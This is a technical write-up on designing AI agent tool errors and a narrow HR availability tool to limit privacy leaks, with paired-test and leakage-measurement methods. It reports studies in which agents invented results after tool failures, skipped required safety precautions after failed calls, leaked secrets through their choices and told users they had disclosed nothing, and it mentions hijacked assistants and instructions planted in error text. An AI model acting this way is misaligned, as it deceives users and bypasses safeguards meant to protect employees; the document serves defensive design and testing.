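However, a detailed error helps a hijacked assistant as much as an honest one. *Error hardening*, GraphQL's guide for developers who use the query language, warns that errors can also expose credentials and query plans. Detail is also of little use after a refusal. If the managers' assistant is not allowed to open Lindt's file, changing the request won't help, so the assistant only needs to know to stop.

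Helpful error messages therefore conflict with privacy only in a fairly narrow set of cases. A tool can explain a malformed date without revealing private data, and explaining a refusal rarely helps. The difficult cases are business rules that depend on hidden data, such as a bonus limit based on salary, because any message that explained the fix would reveal that data.

### What the agent loses

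After a failed call, an agent has to decide whether to repeat it, change it or stop. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, examined 21 failures from ten public MCP servers to see what the servers' replies contributed to that decision. Typed fields have a fixed meaning that ordinary code can read.

| What the reply establishes | Typed fields alone | Typed fields and text |
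|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 | 21 |
| What general kind of response is needed | 8 | 19 |
| The cause | 0 | 19 |
| What to change | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when it is safe to repeat the call | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the useful information was in the text, which a uniform error replaces. The sample is small, and Mehan caused only harmless failures, so it contains no timeouts or rate limits.

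In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from 71.9% of their errors on average in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. Some of this gap probably arises because hard tasks make both recovery and success less likely.

A tool has to mark an error as an error, even if it explains little about it. A designer might hide Lindt's salary by returning `[REDACTED]` with the status "ok". Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested replies like this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model. In 45.3% of cases, the model presented an invented or unusable value as the answer or gave a false reason for not answering. It never did so when a server error or timeout was returned with the status "error".

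Refusals are not quite as safe. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents reported failure honestly after 78.1% of permission denials and made something up after 15.3%. They made something up after 38.3% of partial results, so a clear refusal is still better than an incomplete record. The company can also reduce dishonest answers by adjusting the prompt. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% across all the failures they tested.

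### What the developer loses

Suppose a manager complains that the assistant can't open a leave file. The manager may lack permission, the file may be missing or sealed, or the tool may have a bug. A uniform error makes these causes look the same in the conversation.

Anthropic advises developers to count tool errors, because many invalid arguments may mean that a tool's description is unclear. If every failure returns the same message, developers also can't spot this pattern by counting messages.

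This loss is easier to repair than the agent's, because a developer can also consult the log of real causes.

### Detours after a failure

An agent that can't fix a call may look for another way to finish its task. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the failed call is a safety measure in *The Detour Is the Danger*. They gave seven models 12 tasks that each required a precaution, which was backing up a file before changing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or checking access before querying a database. Each model did each task three times under each of three conditions, for 756 runs in all. The tools worked normally in one condition, failed at random in another, and failed specifically at the precaution in the third.

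Agents continued without the precaution after a failure in 41 of 249 runs with targeted faults (16.5%) and 9 of 247 with random faults (3.6%). Random faults hit the precaution less often, which explains part of the difference. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so a check of the final result would have missed the problem. Agents also acted without the required protection in 84 of 251 runs even though nothing had failed.

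A follow-up with four models varied how the tool reported the failure. Agents dropped the precaution in 43 of 143 runs when the reported status was "failure", 44 of 143 when it was "incomplete" and 48 of 142 when it was "unknown". These differences are small enough to be due to chance. This is the closest available evidence on vague errors, but it is indirect because the replies differed in the reported status, not in how fully they explained the cause.

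Vague errors probably still make detours somewhat more likely for some models, because an agent that keeps guessing at a fix will meet more failures. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, detours rose from 7 to 16 to 20 out of 36 runs as the number of injected failures went from one to three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend (13, 10 and 11).

The company assistant can leak information by trying to work around a blocked tool call. If `get_leave_file` denies access to Lindt's file, the assistant might email one of her clients to ask whether she is on leave.

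Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, checks the required conditions just before each sensitive action, whichever tool the agent uses. In 864 further runs, agents acted without protection 97 times, always with ARGUS switched off. With the checks on, the wording of the refusal affected how many tasks the agents finished. After faults, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with a generic refusal and 21 of 33 with guidance on a safe alternative. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with the generic refusal and 35 of 35 with the guidance.

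That seems to conflict with Lian and colleagues' advice to leave recovery suggestions out of refusals. But ARGUS would have blocked an unsafe workaround regardless of the guidance. A company can get some of the same protection by building a precaution into the tool. If `send_email` scans every message itself, the assistant can't skip the scan when the scanner is down.

### Explaining mistakes in the request

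The easiest compromise is to explain in full any failure that depends only on the request, since these errors reveal no stored data. The Python kit does much of this automatically by checking arguments against the tool's schema before the tool's code runs.

Existing software tends to follow a slightly different rule, hiding internal errors but explaining the caller's mistakes. For example, fastmcp_core, a library for building MCP servers, can replace an internal error such as "Connection failed at /etc/secrets/db.conf" with "Internal server error", while keeping messages such as "Missing field 'name'". This hides the server's internals, but asking for a leave file that doesn't exist is also the caller's mistake, and explaining it would reveal that the employee isn't on leave.

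The Python guide has a similar gap. It suggests asking whether a smarter model could have avoided the error, which is a good test of whether a message would help but doesn't check whether the message is safe. The guide counts a missing database row as something to tell the model.

### Reference numbers

A tool can add a random reference code to its error message and store the real cause under that code in a restricted log. The assistant might receive "You do not have permission to open this leave file, or it does not exist. Reference 7KQ2M9XD." A manager can pass the code to someone who is allowed to look it up.

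Eight characters from an alphabet of 32 give 2⁴⁰ possible references. With 10,000 errors in the log, the chance that any two share a reference is about

10,000² / (2 × 2⁴⁰) ≈ 1 in 22,000.

A random number carries no information about the cause, but small changes to the design can undo this:

- **Numbers in sequence** show how many other errors occurred between two calls.
- **Numbers calculated from the cause** come out the same for the same kind of failure, so the assistant can tell failures apart.
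- **Numbers on only some errors** separate those failures from the rest.

GraphQL's *Error masking* recommends logging full details with an identifier, but also says that masked errors should "remain distinguishable for debugging". When a tool returns the same error for different failures to protect privacy, only the log should distinguish them.

Knowing an error's reference number must not be enough to read its log entry. The MCP specification says that a server should check the caller's permission each time someone uses a handle, which is an identifier that a tool issues for something like a shopping basket. The same rule suits error numbers. A help desk should also check permission before discussing an error, because a reply such as "that file is sealed" reveals what the tool withheld.

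Reference numbers help the developer but not the agent. Anthropic found that Claude makes more mistakes with arbitrary identifiers than with meaningful names, so models may also miscopy these numbers. The agent program should therefore show the number to the user directly.

### Test systems with invented data

In a test system with invented employees, `get_leave_file` can safely give developers complete errors and tracebacks. These show how the software works but reveal nothing about real employees such as Lindt.

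The test data has to be invented from scratch. If the company copies its real records and changes only the names, an employee on parental leave with a salary of 84,000 is still easy to recognise. Anthropic advises testing on realistic data and warns against overly simple test environments. For the leave tool, realistic data would include sealed files, overlapping leave and two employees with the same name.

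Some faults occur only with real records, such as when an old payroll system has saved a date in the wrong format. Debugging these faults still requires the restricted log.

The greater danger is that someone accidentally leaves detailed errors on in the live system. In fastmcp_core, a single boolean setting controls whether the library hides internal errors. GraphQL's guide recommends hiding them by default. A stricter option is to leave the code for detailed errors out of the live version, so that no setting can turn them on.

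### A few fixed recovery hints

A tool can tell the agent what to do next without explaining why. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) used three fixed sentences in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. One says the failure is temporary and the agent should repeat the call, another says to correct the value named in the error, and the last says to stop and tell the user.

On ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected faults, the hints raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. They made no measurable difference on another benchmark, Loud/Quiet. In a small test, a data service refused access to a coding agent. The agent reported the refusal in all 12 runs with the hints and in 7 of 12 without them. It also wrote a file of invented results in 5 of the runs without hints.

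Woo and colleagues' software had to infer the kind of failure from the error text and gave the right hint for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A program given the exact kind of fault did 17 to 19 points better. A tool usually has access to the cause of its failure, so its designer can set the hint directly.

Telling the agent what to do next may also help more than telling it the cause of an error. In a test with two small models, Mehan found that adding a cause code did not improve their choices. The better model chose the preferred response in 42 of 105 cases without the code and in 39 with it. When the reply stated the preferred response in a sentence, that model chose it in all 105 cases. This mostly measures whether a model follows instructions, but that is all the company needs it to do after a refusal.

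A choice among three hints can reveal up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per call if it depends on stored data. For example, if the tool returns "retry later" for a sealed file and "stop" for a missing one, the hint reveals that the sealed file exists. Both cases should return "stop". "Retry later" is safe for a general outage, when every request would fail whatever the records contain.

Woo and colleagues warn that a repeated call can duplicate an action, so `send_email` should not suggest a retry unless the system can detect duplicates.

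For 10 of 13 models, a hint also worked better in a new user message after the failed call than inside the tool's reply. But Woo and colleagues copied the error text into that message too, which could lead a model to treat an instruction planted in the error as if it came from the user. An agent program should put only the fixed hint in the user message.

### Logs are observers too

A restricted log contains the details that the uniform error omits, so anyone who can read the log may learn that the assistant asked for Lindt's file and that the file exists.

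Copies also build up elsewhere. Under the MCP specification, clients should log tool use for audits, and many companies send traces of their agents' calls to an outside monitoring service. A security monitor such as Chinaei's ARM keeps its own record of denials. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore require the privacy check to run before a call's arguments reach any log, trace or retry queue.

Redaction works best before a log entry is written. An entry could hold the time, the reference number, a cause from a fixed list and the line of code that failed, but no arguments or record contents. Tracebacks need particular care because an exception often contains the value that caused it, such as an employee's name. Replacing names with hashes, which are codes calculated from the names, is not enough, because anyone who knows the names of a company's 200 employees can hash them all and compare the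 results. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents this, but if a name always gets the same code, the log still shows how often someone asked about that employee.

Even a short entry is sensitive if it links an employee to a cause. The company could split the record so that developers see the reference number and the cause, while HR sees the reference number and the employee's name. Neither log alone reveals Mara Lindt's status. But if a manager tells a developer "I asked about Mara Lindt and got 7KQ2M9XD", the developer can look up the cause and learn her status, so HR should handle reports that name a person.

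The assistant and any AI system that helps with debugging must not have access to either log, even through a general search tool. Anthropic suggests pasting transcripts of test runs into its coding agent, Claude Code, to analyze them. This is harmless when the transcripts involve invented staff, but pasting live logs would give another agent both the private data and any malicious instructions in the errors.

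The longer the company keeps its error log, the more a stolen copy reveals. At 40 failed requests a day, a log kept for 30 days holds 1,200 entries, and one kept for a year holds 14,600. The company could delete individual entries once managers are unlikely to report the problem, and keep only monthly totals for each cause. It would also have to delete the entries from backups and from the monitoring service's copy. Small totals can still identify people. If the only sealed-file error in June followed a dispute that everyone in the office knew about, colleagues could guess whose file it was.

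## Redesigning and testing one tool

When managers ask the company assistant to plan cover, it usually needs only one fact from the personnel database: whether someone is available on certain dates. `get_staff_record` returns far more. The company can replace it with a narrower tool, then test whether anything else about Mara Lindt leaks.

### The original tool

In Model Context Protocol's format, the original definition looks like this:

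```json
{
  "name": "get_staff_record",
  "description": "Returns an employee's full personnel record.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "name": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["name"]
  }
}
```

The definition has no output schema, so the tool may return any text, and it returns the whole record. One call gives the assistant Lindt's salary, her leave status and everything else on file. When a call fails, the tool returns one of three errors:

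- "No employee has this name."
- "You may not view this employee's record."
- "HR has sealed this record."

From these, the assistant can learn whether somebody works at the company and whether HR has sealed their record, perhaps because of a dispute.

The tool also emails the employee each time someone views the record, but its description doesn't mention this. This side effect leaks information about the manager. If Lindt gets such an email the day before a meeting about redundancies, she may guess that her job is at risk.

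### The replacement

The new tool answers one question about one employee:

```json
{
  "name": "check_availability",
  "description": "Checks whether an employee is available on every working day from start to end. 'unavailable' means that the tool has no answer, not that the employee is away. Limit: five calls a session.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "name": { "type": "string" },
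      "start": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
      "end": { "type": "string", "format": "date" }
    },
    "required": ["name", "start", "end"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "string",
    "enum": ["yes", "no", "unavailable"]
  }
}
```

The tool returns the same error, "unavailable", for a missing employee, a forbidden or sealed record, a database fault and every call after the fifth. An impossible date, such as 31 February, still gets a full explanation and doesn't count towards the limit, because that error depends only on the request.

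The output schema restricts only part of the reply. Under the MCP specification, a result's `structuredContent` field must match the schema, but the server should also include a text copy for older clients, and the schema doesn't cover that text. If a developer wrote "No, she is on parental leave" there, the reply would still be valid. The text must therefore contain only the one-word answer. The tool should also set the `isError` flag with every "unavailable" and never with "yes" or "no", so that the flag adds no information to the answer.

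The new tool doesn't email the employee. Employees may reasonably want to know who checks on them, so the tool records each call in an access log, and HR sends everyone a monthly summary.

Google's *Freebusy* documents a similar interface for calendars. It returns the start and end of each busy period but no event details. This reveals much less than a full calendar but more than a yes or no, because the list of busy periods can be long. The interface also returns separate error reasons, such as `notFound` and `internalError`, which `check_availability` would merge.

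The company also has to decide what counts as a session. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July that the standard no longer has built-in sessions. A server can link calls with a handle instead, but if the limit is tied to that handle, a hijacked assistant could get around it by asking for a new handle. It is safer to count calls by the signed-in manager, whose credentials come with every request, and to treat each working day as one session. The server should count a call before it looks anything up, so that every valid request counts equally against the limit, whatever the answer.

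### What five answers can still reveal

Each call has three possible replies, so five calls have

3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of replies,

which carry at most log₂ 243 ≈ 7.9 bits. An attacker can't raise this limit by choosing each question in light of the earlier answers, because those answers are already part of the count.

The figure excludes timing. If the tool could reply at either of two times, each call would have six distinguishable outcomes, and the limit would rise to log₂ 6⁵ ≈ 12.9 bits. The tool therefore needs a fixed reply time.

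The tool cannot reveal Lindt's salary, however many times the assistant calls it, as long as its code never reads the salary. The kind of leave is less well protected. Suppose the assistant knows that Lindt is away and will return at the start of one of the next 32 weeks. It can find the week in five calls by halving the range each time, because 2⁵ = 32. If she is away for another 30 weeks, her leave is probably not a holiday.

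The company could prevent this search by accepting only dates in the next four weeks. An absence with five weeks left would then look the same as one with 30 weeks left, at least until some of those weeks had passed.

Even with the daily limit, one manager's assistant can collect 100 answers, or up to 158 bits, over 20 working days. A further limit on calls about each employee, such as ten a month, would keep most of those bits from being about Lindt.

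### Lost tasks and a second tool

With the new tool alone, the assistant can no longer do several jobs:

- **Pay letters:** it can't draft a letter that states Lindt's salary.
- **Leave rules:** it can't work out which rules apply to her, because it doesn't know what kind of leave she is on.
- **Return dates:** it can't tell a manager when she will be back, except by using several calls to search for the date.
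- **Team cover:** it can't check a team of eight, because that would take eight calls.
- **Spelling mistakes:** it can't tell a misspelled name from a forbidden record, and the mistake uses up a call.

Much of the team planning would need only a count of the people who are away. Pay letters and leave rules require more sensitive data than most sessions need.

The company could have `check_availability` return one of the three kinds of leave instead of "no". The tool would then have five possible replies, and five calls could leak up to log₂ 5⁵ ≈ 11.6 bits. That limit would apply to every session, even when a manager only wanted to know whether Lindt was free on Thursday.

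A second tool, `get_leave_type`, is better if only some callers need the extra fact. HR could grant permission for it separately. The MCP specification lets a server list only the tools that a caller's credentials permit, so the tool would not appear in the ordinary assistant's list.

Splitting the tool achieves little if the same assistant can call both halves freely, because a hijacked assistant would call both. The second tool needs its own authorisation, and ideally only an assistant without `search_web` or `send_email` should have it. If almost every task needs both facts, one wider tool is simpler and probably no more dangerous.

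### A paired test

A paired test sends the same request to two databases that differ only in one secret and compares everything each observer sees in the two cases. It checks non-interference for one pair of databases at a time.

The new tool has to reveal whether Lindt is available, so most pairs should keep her availability the same and change something else. *AgentSecBench* (2026) calls this kind of guarantee "noninterference with permitted leakage". The table shows what four pairs should produce.

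| Difference between the two databases | Original tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lindt is on holiday or on parental leave, on the same dates | Different text | "No" both times |
| She earns 84,000 or 61,000 | Different text | The same reply both times |
| HR has sealed her record, or she doesn't work at the company | Different errors | "Unavailable" both times |
| She is at work or away | Different text | "Yes" or "no", as intended |

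In the last pair, the assistant may see a difference, but the search company and other outsiders should not.

A tester could run each pair as follows:

1. Fill both databases with the same invented staff, then change one fact in one of them.
2. Reset the caches, call counts and clocks, so that the first run can't affect the second.
3. Send the same request to each database.
4. Record the complete reply, all outgoing requests and emails, the size and timing of network traffic, and the logs.
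5. Run the request again on an unchanged copy of one database, to find details that vary anyway, such as random reference numbers.
6. Compare the two sets of records for each observer separately.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) gives a useful checklist for testing multi-agent systems. It covers the final answer, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, visible reasoning and logs, and any files or other artifacts the system produces. It doesn't cover the timing and size of network traffic, so a tester has to add those.

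*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends putting fictitious names and record numbers into test data, then automatically searching for them in places where they shouldn't appear. This finds copied data quickly, but it misses facts that the assistant reveals through its choice of action.

When no model is involved, the comparison can be exact. A tester can send the request once for each of the company's 1,024 possible salaries and check that all the replies are identical. This covers all 523,776 pairs of salaries without testing each pair separately.

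### When the model answers differently each time

An agent may behave differently in two runs on the same database, so a single difference proves nothing. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature (how randomly it picks words) to zero. But Ogundoyin and Ikram found that even with a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed, only 84% of events were identical. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran a security benchmark twice under identical conditions with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 13.8% of the verdicts changed.

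They measure this background variation first, then compare how often each outcome occurs, because comparing individual runs can miss a leak. Suppose the assistant opens a certain link in 50% of runs when Lindt is at work and 60% when she is away. Two runs on different databases then disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5). Two runs on the first database also disagree half the time, so only the frequencies show a difference.

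Bounite and Iklassov use a randomisation test to judge whether a defence changes the success rate of attacks. A tester can adapt it to look for leaks:

1. Run the agent six times on each database, in random order.
2. Calculate the difference in how often the assistant opened the link.
3. Divide the 12 results into two groups of six in all 924 possible ways, and calculate the difference for each.
4. Find the share of these divisions in which the difference is at least as large as the real one.

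This share is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the secret had no effect. If the assistant opens the link in all six runs on one database and none on the other, only 2 of the 924 divisions are as extreme, so the p-value is about 0.002. If it opens the link in five runs on one and one run on the other, 74 divisions are at least as extreme and the p-value is 0.08, which most researchers would not treat as significant. Six runs per database can therefore find only strong leaks. To reliably detect a difference between opening the link in 50% of runs and in 60%, a tester would need nearly 400 runs on each database.

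Everything except the secret, including the order of the agent's tool list, has to be the same for both databases or vary at random. Bounite and Iklassov found that reversing that order changed the success rate of attacks by up to 19 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, attacks succeeded 193 times out of 400 in one order and 118 in the other.

The order of the runs matters too. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared 244 pairs of runs that differed only in a secret, which neither run disclosed directly. They trained a classifier to tell the two runs apart using features such as the number of tool calls. At five turns, it was right 56.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They don't count this as a side-channel leak because they had always generated the same member of each pair first, so the order could explain the result.

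*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) avoided such problems in a large test of browser agents running on six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent first learned a private fact on one website, such as the user's trade union. It then did a task on a second website, which offered one option for each possible fact and a general option that revealed nothing. The researchers varied the fact, shuffled the options and included sessions in which the agent knew no fact.

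Agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions, even though the user had told them not to reveal personal details. When the secret was different, they chose that same option only 1.2% of the time. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing. A tester should therefore read the website's log instead of trusting the agent's account.

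The results also support giving the assistant less data. When the first task required the secret, agents chose the matching option 71 percentage points more often than agents that knew no secret. When the task required only other details from the same page, the difference was 32 points, and agents noted the secret in their memory much less often (25.5% compared with 93.3%). With `check_availability`, the assistant never receives the kind of leave, so it can't note it in memory.

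### Why passing doesn't prove safety

A test covers only the requests, secrets and observers that the tester chose. If a fault affects only salaries above 80,000, a test that compares 61,000 with 70,000 won't detect it. A tester who doesn't record network traffic will also miss a timing leak.

A test can also miss a rare leak by chance. If 300 runs reveal no leak, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level, which may be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times. Shahriar and colleagues warn that a result statistically compatible with zero does not prove that there is no side channel. A new model may also behave differently from the one tested, so the company should repeat the agent tests after every update.

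The 7.9-bit limit holds for any model as long as the tool always gives one of three possible replies, takes the same fixed time to give it, and enforces the limit of five calls. Testing the tool can uncover bugs that break these conditions.

### Measuring leakage with CIPL

A paired test can show that something leaks without showing how much an attacker could recover. Huang and colleagues measure that amount with CIPL (Channel Inversion for Privacy Leakage). For each trial, they compare the private items that the agent used (*U*) with those that an attacker can recover (*V*).

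A trial counts as a leak if *V* contains anything, and as a complete leak if *V* contains everything in *U*. For example, suppose the company assistant reads Lindt's salary and leave status but reveals only her leave status in a search. *U* then has two items and *V* has one, so the trial is a leak but not a complete one.

Huang and colleagues tested five models in a small tool-using system with five private items. They ran 30 hostile prompts that asked for exact copies of the data, using five random seeds. In one arrangement, the attacker could see the arguments of tool calls. In the other, the system echoed a tool's result to the attacker. The researchers then removed the explicit requests for private data but kept the rest of the task. The table shows the percentage of trials with a leak.

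| Model | Hostile prompts, arguments | Hostile prompts, echoed results | Ordinary prompts, arguments | Ordinary prompts, echoed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.0 | 36.7 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 26.7 | 37.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 30.7 | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 100 | 0 | 2.0 |

DeepSeek leaked in every trial with hostile prompts and in none with ordinary ones. A company that tested it only with ordinary prompts would have concluded it was safe.

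GPT-4o leaked something through arguments in 99.3% of trials, but leaked everything in only 48.7%. The figures for Qwen3.5-Plus are less reliable. Its leak rate through arguments had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across seeds, and it leaked in every trial of another comparison in the same paper, apparently with the same settings.

A company should also test with ordinary requests, not just hostile prompts, because the agents that Shahriar and colleagues tested revealed secrets while doing ordinary tasks on websites with no malicious text. CIPL, as Huang and colleagues applied it, would miss many of these leaks because they looked for private items in the content of arguments and results, not in the agent's choice of action.

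Automatic checks can also miss leaks in text. Huang and colleagues examined 200 outputs by hand and found useful private information in 100, including 12 that exact matching had missed. Exact matching can miss a leak when a model paraphrases or shortens the data.

The leak rates are a poor guide to how much a current assistant would leak, because the system was artificial and some of the models are old. But the company can use the same method to compare its two tools. With `get_staff_record`, *U* can include Lindt's salary, and a hostile prompt may get it into *V*. `check_availability` adds at most five answers about dates to *U*.
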